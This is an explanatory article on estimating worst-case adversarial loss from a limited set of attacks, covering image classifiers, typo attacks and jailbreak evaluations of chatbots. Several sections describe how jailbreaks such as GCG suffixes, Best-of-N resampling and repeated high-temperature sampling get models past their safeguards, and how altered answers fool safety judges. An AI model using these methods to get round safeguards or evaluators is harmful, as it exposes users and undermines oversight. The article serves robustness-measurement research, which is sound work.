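# Estimating worst-case adversarial loss from a subset of attacks

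## Adversarial loss and why it is rarely computed exactly

Adversarial loss measures how badly a machine-learning model performs when an attacker picks its inputs. Interest in it dates from the early 2010s, when researchers found that they could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples. Later work found adversarial examples for text classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots. An attacker usually wants a chatbot to give a harmful answer that its developers trained it not to give.

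A model's ordinary test score is an average over inputs that nobody has tampered with, so it can be excellent even when an attacker could make the model fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately, so those odds don't apply. Evaluators who care about attackers therefore want the worst case, but for most models they cannot compute it, so they run a manageable number of attacks and report the worst result.

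### Definitions

A loss scores one prediction against the correct answer, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, a smoother loss that rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer.

The worst case depends on the threat model, which is the set of rules for what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, a common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The full attack set of an original input contains every changed version that the rules allow. An attack algorithm searches this set and returns one changed input.

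Adversarial loss takes each original input, finds the highest loss anywhere in its full attack set, and averages these highest losses over the inputs that the model is likely to meet. In symbols, for a model $m$, inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$ from a distribution $D$, a loss $\ell$ and a full attack set $S(x)$:

$$L(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sup_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(m(x'), y)\right]$$

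Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\sup$, the supremum, is the maximum wherever a maximum exists. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this expression as the target for training robust models, and Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call it adversarial risk. The expression takes the worst case around each input and averages across inputs, so a model can have a low adversarial loss and still fail badly on a few original inputs.

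The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge or resources. Those parts of the threat model limit which attack algorithms a real attacker could run, while $L$ is the loss when the attacker always finds the worst allowed input.

Proxy loss is the figure that evaluators can compute. They choose a collection $A$ of attack algorithms, run each on every input, and keep the highest loss that any of them reaches:

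$$\hat{L}_A(m) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a \in A} \ell(m(a(x,y)), y)\right]$$

The gap is $L(m) - \hat{L}_A(m)$. Uesato and colleagues define it for a single attack algorithm and call it the model's obscurity to that attack. It is large when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

Most published results use 0-1 loss and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model gets right under every allowed change. This equals one minus the adversarial 0-1 loss, so a proxy loss that is too low makes the reported robust accuracy too high.

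Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 unmodified images. One attack algorithm fools it on 30 of them, and another fools it on 25, including 10 on which the first attack failed. The proxy loss is 0.40, because it takes the maximum over attacks for each image before averaging, so an image counts as lost if either attack succeeds. If a complete search would have found a fooling change for 55 images, the adversarial loss is 0.55 and the gap is 0.15. The evaluator would report a robust accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 45%, and could not detect the difference from their own data.

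### The size of the full attack set

Checking every allowed input would give the exact adversarial loss, but this quickly becomes impossible. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows this with typos. The attacker may make one edit to each word: insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last letters unchanged. The word "the" then has 78 forms, counting 51 distinct insertions, one deletion, 25 replacements and the original word. "Movie" has 182, "was" has 78 and "miserable" has 390. The attacker chooses independently for each word, so the numbers multiply, and the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants.

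A computer that ran the model a million times a second would get through those in about seven minutes, but four words is a very short text. On SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the same rules give an average of $10^{97}$ variants per example. The longest examples dominate this average, but the typical example still has far too many variants to check. The number of variants depends on the rules as much as on the text. When Jones and colleagues applied an earlier threat model, which allows typos in at most two words, the average fell to 5 million.

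Word substitution attacks are also too numerous to check exhaustively. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word of a film review with any word from a short list of similar ones. The median review in their data has $10^{31}$ variants, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$. Checking every variant of the median review at a million per second would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ years, so they computed a certified bound, a proved ceiling on the loss, instead of the loss itself.

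Checking every possible attack is even harder for images. A picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values. Under the 8-step rule each value has up to 17 settings, so the full attack set holds up to $17^{3072}$ pictures, or about $10^{3780}$. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this threat model and treats the robust accuracy it reports as an upper bound, since a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower it.

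The worst-case loss can be easy to compute even when the attack set is large. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and compares the total with a threshold, the signs of the weights directly determine the worst allowed change to an image. Neural networks generally have no such formula. Their loss rises and falls irregularly across the attack set, so a search that has covered one region usually cannot rule out a higher loss elsewhere. One exception is the text classifier that Jones and colleagues built, which maps most variants of a sentence to a few codes, a structure that ordinary networks lack.

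Adversarial loss is harder to define for language models. Researchers can limit the set of attacks, as *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) does by considering every string of up to $l$ tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker might add to the end of a harmful request. The number of strings grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power $l$, reaching about $10^{90}$ for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token ending. Most research on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards, sets no such limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker may usually type anything, and that no formula determines whether an answer is harmful. Evaluators commonly leave that decision to a second language model, whose mistakes then affect the loss. A chatbot's adversarial loss has a definite value only once someone has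 specified the requests, the permitted prompts and the judge.

### Searching by gradient

On images, the standard way to look for a high loss without checking everything is projected gradient descent. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point in the full attack set. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest, and takes a step that way. If the step leaves the attack set, the algorithm moves the image back to the nearest allowed point, and then it repeats. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, one step is

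$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(m(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the move back into the set. (The name says descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) The gradient has to come from a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow.

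Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They acknowledged that there might still be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks would not find. The method is still routinely used, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports robust accuracy against it alongside newer attacks. It does not carry over directly to text, because there is no small step from one word towards another.

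### Three things called a subset

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) is about what trained models leak, but it also contains a typical robustness test. The researchers ran AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attack algorithms, on 1,024 validation images. The test relied on subsets in three ways: the algorithms tried a tiny part of each image's full attack set, the package contains only four of the many attack algorithms that exist, and the 1,024 images stand in for all the images the model might be given.

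Researchers can try only some of the allowed inputs. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on paraphrase attacks, separately defines a model's vulnerability over the finite list of paraphrases tried and its vulnerability over the whole continuous set. One paraphrase that flips the prediction proves a weakness in both senses, but a failed search is evidence only about the list. The paper recommends that researchers publish the search procedure alongside the failure.

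An evaluator who leaves out an algorithm misses any inputs that only that algorithm would have found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticises AutoAttack on this ground, because the package cannot show how close its result is to the worst case, and a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. For a fixed set of test examples, untried inputs and missing algorithms can only lower the proxy loss or leave it unchanged, because the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set.

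Sampling the test examples, unlike sampling the attacks, adds noise in both directions, because a random sample may happen to contain easy cases or hard ones. The noise shrinks as the sample grows. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. With 40 prompts it would run from roughly 35% to 65%, and with 1,024 from 47% to 53%. Small samples are still common. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and the more recent *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 50 and claims no statistical significance for its success rates. With few examples, the measured proxy loss can even exceed the true adversarial loss by chance. Using more examples reduces this error, but not the error from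 leaving out attacks.

The two problems are linked because the strongest attacks often require the most compute, so evaluators can run them on the fewest prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to append to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings.

*MIXAT* (2025) introduces MixAT, a method for training language models to withstand jailbreaks, and compares it with an earlier method, CAT. The main tests used 40 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. To check whether 40 were enough, the researchers repeated part of the evaluation on 240 prompts, but left out the GCG attack because it would have taken six days per model on one graphics processor. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded, for three versions of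 Zephyr-7B.

| Version | 40 prompts, without GCG | 240 prompts, without GCG | 40 prompts, with GCG (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 in each |
| CAT | 70.0 | 56.2 | 40.0 to 70.0 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 6.7 | 12.5 to 17.5 |

Going from 40 prompts to 240 lowered the measured success rate for CAT and raised it for MixAT, and sampling noise can move results in either direction. The rise for MixAT is unsurprising because zero successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate of almost 9%. The fall for CAT may have little to do with the prompts, since the attacks are themselves random and repeating them on the same 40 prompts gave success rates from 40% to 70%. The 40 prompts were the first 40 on the list outside the copyright category, not a random sample, so the usual confidence intervals apply only if the order of the list is arbitrary.

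The researchers concluded that their 40 prompts were a good proxy for the full set. For the attacks in the check, the three versions ranked the same on all 240 prompts. But the check left out GCG, which affects MixAT's score more than the extra 200 prompts do. In each of the three runs that included GCG, its success rate against MixAT equalled the combined rate of all the attacks, so the attacks that need less compute added nothing.

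## Why a subset of attacks understates the loss, and what the argument assumes

Adding an attack, such as GCG in the tests of MixAT, can only raise the proxy loss or leave it unchanged. The proxy loss provably never exceeds the adversarial loss if every attack obeys the threat model and the evaluator measures every loss correctly. These assumptions are fairly safe for image classifiers but often fail for chatbots, in which case an evaluation can report more failures than the model really has.

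### The proof

Take one original input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Every attack algorithm $a$ in the collection $A$ returns an input from the full attack set $S(x)$. The loss there is one of the losses over which the supremum ranges, so

$$\ell(m(a(x,y)), y) \le \sup_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(m(x'), y).$$

This holds for every attack in $A$, including whichever one reaches the highest loss. A quantity that is no larger on any single input is also no larger on average, so averaging over inputs gives

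$$\hat{L}_A(m) \le L(m).$$

If a larger collection $B$ contains all the attacks in $A$, the same steps give $\hat{L}_A(m) \le \hat{L}_B(m) \le L(m)$.

The proof holds even if the attacks are weak. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B with code that did not account for an invisible white-space token at the start of the model's answers. After 250 steps the attack had succeeded on 63% of prompts, compared with 91% when the token was handled correctly. If the scoring was right, both figures are valid lower bounds on the loss, but the one from the buggy code is less informative.

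With 0-1 loss, the gap is the share of inputs on which the model can be made to fail but no attack in $A$ succeeds. It is zero when each breakable input is broken by at least one attack in $A$, which evaluators can guarantee only under special mathematical conditions. A stronger collection of attacks $B$ gives a lower bound on the gap, because $L - \hat{L}_A$ is at least $\hat{L}_B - \hat{L}_A$. Uesato and colleagues applied this bound to a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. The defence kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation and 0% under theirs. Since accuracy cannot fall below zero, the original gap was exactly 0.75.

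Testing only a subset of attacks makes a model look safer than it is. Measured loss and attack success rate come out too low, and robust accuracy comes out too high. Some evaluators instead report the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over inputs, which Carlini and colleagues list as another common definition of robustness. This distance also comes out too high, because a search that finds one successful change may have missed a smaller one.

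Ordinary test loss averages over a random sample, so its expected value is the true average, and more test examples bring it closer to that value. Computing the proxy loss on more images, even a million, makes it more precise but does not correct for the attacks left out of the subset.

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the shortfall into three parts. First, evaluators replace the vague set of all images that look the same to a person with a precise set, such as the images in which no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, which leaves out some changes a real attacker could use. Second, their attacks maximize a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. Third, the search may stop before it reaches the maximum of that smooth loss.

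Even a perfect search can miss an image that the model misclassifies, because the search maximises a smooth loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If one attacked image gives the correct class 0.40 and two rival classes 0.30 each, the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the model is still right. If another gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.50, the cross-entropy is only 0.80, but the model is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first image. Xia and colleagues found that some failed attacks on a classifier trained on attacked images had raised the loss as much as successful ones, but had spread the probability over several wrong classes.

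### Five inputs and four attacks

In this invented example, a cross marks an input on which the attack makes the model fail.

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | | | | × |
| 2 | × | × | | | × |
| 3 | | × | × | | × |
| 4 | | | | × | × |
| 5 | | | | | |
| Success rate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The mean success rate over the four attacks is 0.3, and the best single attack reaches 0.4. If we run A1 and A2 and count an input as lost when either succeeds, the loss is 0.6. All four attacks together give 0.8, which is the proxy loss for the whole collection. The true adversarial loss is either 0.8 or 1.0, depending on whether some untried change would break input 5.

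A1, A2 and A4 already reach 0.8, so A3 adds nothing. A3 and A4 have the same success rate, but A4 breaks an input that no other attack can break. An evaluator who picked attacks by their individual success rates would have no reason to prefer A4 to A3.

The mean over attacks measures how often a randomly chosen attack succeeds. Unlike the proxy loss, it can fall when attacks are added. For example, adding a fifth attack that breaks nothing would lower the mean to 0.24 and leave the proxy loss at 0.8.

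Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst attack separately for each input, though they say the strongest attack alone often gives nearly the same result. With jailbreaks the difference can be large. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 on each of three models. Choosing the best jailbreak for each request gave 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama-3.1 70B.

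### Attacks that break the rules or change the correct answer

An attack that returns an input from outside $S(x)$ can reach a higher loss than any permitted attack could, in which case the inequality no longer holds. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask attackers to test a defence under the rules it was designed for. An attack that succeeds under other rules may be important, but it does not refute the claim made for the defence.

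For images, a program can check the rule by comparing pixels. Violations are easier to miss in language models. GCG searches over tokens, but users type characters, and some of the token sequences it finds would turn into different tokens if typed. Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack code often lets such sequences through, along with control tokens that users cannot enter. The effect on results may be small. In their test of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts, a stricter filter lowered GCG's success rate from 78% to 77%.

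Attacks can also change the correct answer while staying within the numerical limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, then showed people some of the images that had fooled it. People no longer agreed that one image, originally of a horse, showed a horse. From this small study, the researchers estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of attacked images. A sizeable part of the classifier's 26% error may therefore come from images for which the benchmark's label is no longer correct.

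Such images lie inside the attack set as the benchmark defines it, so the proof still holds and the proxy loss is no higher than $L$. But $L$ itself is too high, because it counts as mistakes some answers that a person would also give. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a limit small enough to keep the true label. Xia and colleagues assumed that everything within the limit looks like the original, so they could treat all three of their errors as underestimates. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this assumption fails at the limit most commonly used for CIFAR-10, so the first of those errors could be an underestimate or an overestimate.

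The problem is worse for text, which has no equivalent of an invisible change. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its output. In one favourable film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic" with "sappy". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct. Human raters scored how well the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed the meaning was the same. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The changes also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of the texts.

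Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The true loss could lie between these figures, because the higher one includes rewordings that changed the meaning, and the lower one leaves out any acceptable rewording that the automatic checks rejected or the search missed.

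In tests of chatbots, the corresponding mistake is to include requests that are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the reported success rates were 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten political requests; seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering a permitted request is not a failure, so counting it as one can raise the measured loss above the true loss.

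### Scoring errors

The automatic judges that score chatbots' answers make mistakes, and false alarms pile up when an attack gets many tries. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and that an attack gets 100 tries at each request. The model never gives a harmful answer. The chance of at least one false alarm per request is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

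so the evaluator reports 63% success against a model whose adversarial loss is zero. To keep this figure below 5%, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless answer in 2,000. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads one answer is likely to misread similar ones, and the false alarms would then build up more slowly.

Judges also miss real successes, which lowers the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the case of one try per request. If the attack truly succeeds at rate $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of the real successes and a share $f$ of the failures, the expected measured rate is

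$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

A judge can be equally accurate on two models' answers and still overestimate an attack's success rate against one model and underestimate it against the other. In one example, the attack succeeds half the time against each model, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model's answers, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second model's answers, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports 46%.

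The direction of the error also depends on the attack's true success rate, $\alpha$. The measured rate is too high whenever $\alpha$ is below $f/(f + 1 - t)$. This threshold is 75% for the model with a reported rate of 60%, and it is 40% for the other model. A more robust model gives more harmless answers that the judge can misread as harmful, so a judge is most likely to overstate the attack success rate on the safest models.

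Souly and colleagues measured the error of early scoring methods. They collected 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, had five people rate each answer, and treated the median rating as the correct score. The table shows the average score from each automatic method minus the average human score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | +0.484 |
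| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned version | −0.023 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 |

The worst method counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, though many such answers were useless to an attacker. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They found a general reason by running jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers forbidden requests anyway. The jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. Their proposed scoring method, StrongREJECT, therefore gives a refusal zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing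 they are.

A judge whose average error is near zero can still overstate the highest of many scores. The HarmBench classifier still differed from the human score by 0.09 on a typical answer. Errors in both directions cancel in an average, but taking the highest score favours those that are too high. This bias may explain some of the rise from 0.74 to 0.95 or more when Souly and colleagues chose the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request.

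Newer judges still make several errors per hundred answers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set as successes, and 3.9% in the second. JADES's developers built the first set, but JADES also performed best on the second. These rates cannot simply replace the 1% in the calculation above, because the second set left out refusals, which are easier to judge.

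The second set contains 330 answers, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench project classified 85.5% of the 330 answers correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were real successes. These rates imply about 30 false alarms and 18 missed successes. Most of these errors would cancel out in the overall success rate, which would be 26% by the judge's labels and 22% by the human labels. They would not cancel out with many tries per request, because missing one success matters little if the judge catches another, whereas a single false alarm is enough to count the request as lost.

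*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports much worse results. It covers attacks on four models, with human labels for 6,642 answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful. People rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flagged answers were real successes. (The paper swaps the percentages for these two counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same answers.

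That does not mean that judges are close to guessing in general, because the collection contains only answers that StrongREJECT had already counted as successes. This excludes the plain refusals that judges handle easily. It also makes it impossible to estimate from the collection how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The share of real successes is still surprisingly low, given that the human labellers were instructed to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the content was wrong.

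False positives from the judge inflated the success rate most for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were real successes. This correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flagged answer. If the judge instead flags ten answers to a request, and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one is harmful is about 92%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. The 22% can't be assumed to hold for other models, because if a model never gives a harmful answer, every flagged answer is a false alarm.

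Some attacks optimize the judge's score directly, which can steer the search towards answers that fool the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one such attack, a version of GCG. On the answers this attack produced from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge ranked harmful answers above harmless ones only 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5,269,564 answers from 25 models. StrongREJECT consistently reported lower success rates, but the difference varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so at least one of the judges must be wrong about many of the answers. Beyer and colleagues also examined a separate case in which an automatic judge found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted about 79% of jailbreak attempts and OpenAI's o1 had resisted 87.5%. Human scoring raised these figures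 to 90% and 92%. The judge had overstated attack success against both models by different amounts, which also distorts the comparison between them.

Judges can err just as badly by missing harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that a change in writing style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 0.24. When they altered the answers specifically to deceive the judges, some judges passed every harmful answer as safe. These errors add to the underestimate that comes from trying too few attacks.

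### Noisy measurements

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack prompt may fail on one try and succeed on the next. The loss for a prompt is then a probability, which the evaluator has to estimate from a limited number of tries. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 attack prompts for the same request, each of which succeeds 10% of the time, and no other prompt would do better. The worst-case loss is then 10%. If the evaluator sends each prompt 50 times and reports the highest success rate, that rate will average about 18%, even if every response is scored correctly, because the highest of the 20 estimates is usually one that chance has raised. With 1,000 tries per prompt, it would average about 12%.

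This happens whenever someone takes the maximum of noisy measurements. If $p_a$ is the true success rate of attack $a$ and $\hat{p}_a$ is a measurement that is correct on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat{p}_a\right] \ge \max_a p_a.$$

The evaluator can remove the error by testing the winning prompt on a fresh set of tries and reporting only those results. In the example, the new tries would average 10%. Carlini and colleagues give related advice for defences that deliberately add randomness. They recommend repeating each step of an attack over several random draws, so that the input it finds also works on new draws.

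Choosing test inputs at random does not cause the same problem. If the loss on each input is exact, taking the maximum for each input and then averaging gives a result that on average equals the proxy loss for all inputs. An evaluator who reports only the attack with the highest success rate on the sample may overstate that attack's success rate on other inputs. But the reported rate cannot exceed the average of the per-input maximums on the same sample, so on average it is still no higher than the adversarial loss.

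### Repeated tries

If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can matter using Generation Exploitation, a method introduced by Huang and colleagues. The method leaves the request unchanged, samples eight answers under each of 49 settings (392 in all), and uses a scoring model to pick the most promising one. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their method and 31% for GCG, which got one answer per request. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of 392 answers is harmful is 98%.

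Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). But the success rate within 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success on each try, and the chance of at least one success grows with more tries. For example, if one request succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the single-try average is 20%, but only the first can succeed within 49 tries. Two requests that each succeed 20% of the time have the same average, but both will almost certainly succeed within 49 tries.

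Sending a model the same unaltered request many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from the earlier comparison, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge flagged at least one answer. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison scored 88%, although with a different judge.

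Whether these extra successes are errors depends on the threat model. If the attacker can ask as often as they like, evaluators should count repeated tries, and the proof applies once $S(x)$ contains sequences of $K$ prompts instead of single prompts. If the provider blocks users after a few refused requests, a figure based on 392 tries is too high. Beyer and colleagues point out that a provider could easily spot many nearly identical requests.

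Evaluators can also understate the loss by trying each prompt too few times. Beyer and colleagues note that most jailbreak tests take only the model's single most probable answer to each prompt. Deployed chatbots sample their answers, so a model that refuses in such a test may still comply on some real attempts, and an attacker who can retry needs it to comply only once.

### When the direction of the error is known

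A subset of attacks most clearly understates the loss when an image classifier always gives the same output for the same image. If every attacked image stays within the limit and still shows what its label names, the proxy loss on the test images cannot exceed their adversarial loss. The proxy loss can exceed the adversarial loss over all images only if the sample happens to contain a larger share of vulnerable images, and a confidence interval accounts for that possibility.

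When an automatic judge scores a chatbot's answers, the estimated loss can be too high or too low. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 requests are breakable and the attacks break 200 of them. The judge correctly flags all 200 but also wrongly flags at least one answer for 15% of the other 800 requests, which adds 120. The evaluator then reports 32%, above the true 30%, even though the attacks missed a third of the breakable requests. If the judge wrongly flagged answers for 10% of the 800 requests, the evaluator would report 28%. The two errors cancel at 12.5%. With 100 independent tries per request, the judge would reach that rate if it wrongly flagged about one harmless answer in 750.

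Evaluators can restore the lower bound by checking the reported successes by hand. They need to confirm that the request is harmful, that a user could have sent the prompt within the allowed number of tries, and that the answer does what the attacker wanted. They don't need to check the apparent failures, because a missed success lowers the reported rate, just as an untried attack does.

Checking a sample may be enough. Beyer and colleagues suggest examining about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Suppose an evaluator reports 60% success, draws 100 of the supposedly broken requests at random, and confirms 80 of them. The 95% interval for the share of reported successes that are real runs from about 71% to 87%. At the low end, the attacks broke about 42% of all requests, which the evaluator can report as a lower bound if the checkers were right.

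## How large the gap is where the true worst case can be computed

Researchers can measure the gap directly for a few models whose true adversarial loss they know exactly or almost exactly. Some built a classifier that sees very few distinct inputs, others gave the attacker only a few ways to change an image, and others computed the exact worst case for small networks. The gaps range from zero to 80 percentage points. Depending on the threat model, the same kind of gradient search can be anywhere from nearly exact to almost useless.

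The gap is easier to interpret alongside the share of breakable inputs that the attack found. An input is breakable if the model classifies it correctly but some allowed change makes the model misclassify it. A gap of two percentage points is small if half of all inputs are breakable, but large if only 4% are.

### Typos

Jones and colleagues put a fixed encoder in front of a classifier, which made it possible to test the classifier on every misspelled variant of a sentence. The encoder replaces each word with a code, and the classifier, a version of the language model BERT, receives only the codes. Variants with the same sequence of codes always get the same prediction, so an evaluator needs to test each distinct sequence only once.

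To build the codes, they sorted 100,000 common English words into clusters and gave each cluster one code. A misspelling takes the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. For example, "aet" could be a typo of "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at", the more common word. A string that is not a typo of any listed word gets a special code for unknown words.

The clusters were formed in two ways. The connected-component method puts any two words that share a typo in the same cluster. As a result, words that share no typo can also end up together. For example, "at" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code. The agglomerative method starts with every word in its own cluster and merges clusters only while the gain in stability outweighs the loss of information. It keeps more words in separate clusters, which helps the classifier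 on clean text but also gives an attacker more codes to choose from.

Even with the agglomerative method, 66% of the SST-2 reviews have a single encoding that covers every allowed variant, as do 25% of the examples in RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most examples in both datasets have fewer than nine encodings, so the evaluator can run them all. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 encodings as failures, which has a negligible effect on the result.

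They also attacked the same models with a beam search, the kind of attack an evaluator would have to use without the encodings. It changes one word at a time and keeps the five most promising versions of the sentence. To save time, it tries only four random typos for a short word and only deletions for a longer one. For "miserable", it tries seven of the 390 allowed forms. The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks, in percent, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

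| Encoding | Clean text | Beam search | Exhaustive test | Share of breakable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 78 |
| Agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 56 |

The gaps are small (0.6 and 2.1 points), mainly because these models have few breakable inputs. The search still missed more than two in five of the agglomerative version's breakable inputs. On individual tasks, the gap ranged from zero to 2.9 points.

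A few misspelled words per example were enough to cause the missed failures. When Jones and colleagues limited the attacker to four misspelled words per example, an exhaustive search did as much damage as one that could misspell every word. The beam search probably missed these failures because it tried so few typos of each word.

Another attacker can shuffle the inner letters of each word. The connected-component method gives every shuffled form of a word the same code, so its accuracy is 81.4% on clean text, under attack and in the worst case, and the gap is zero. A beam search using the same shuffles cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 15.7%.

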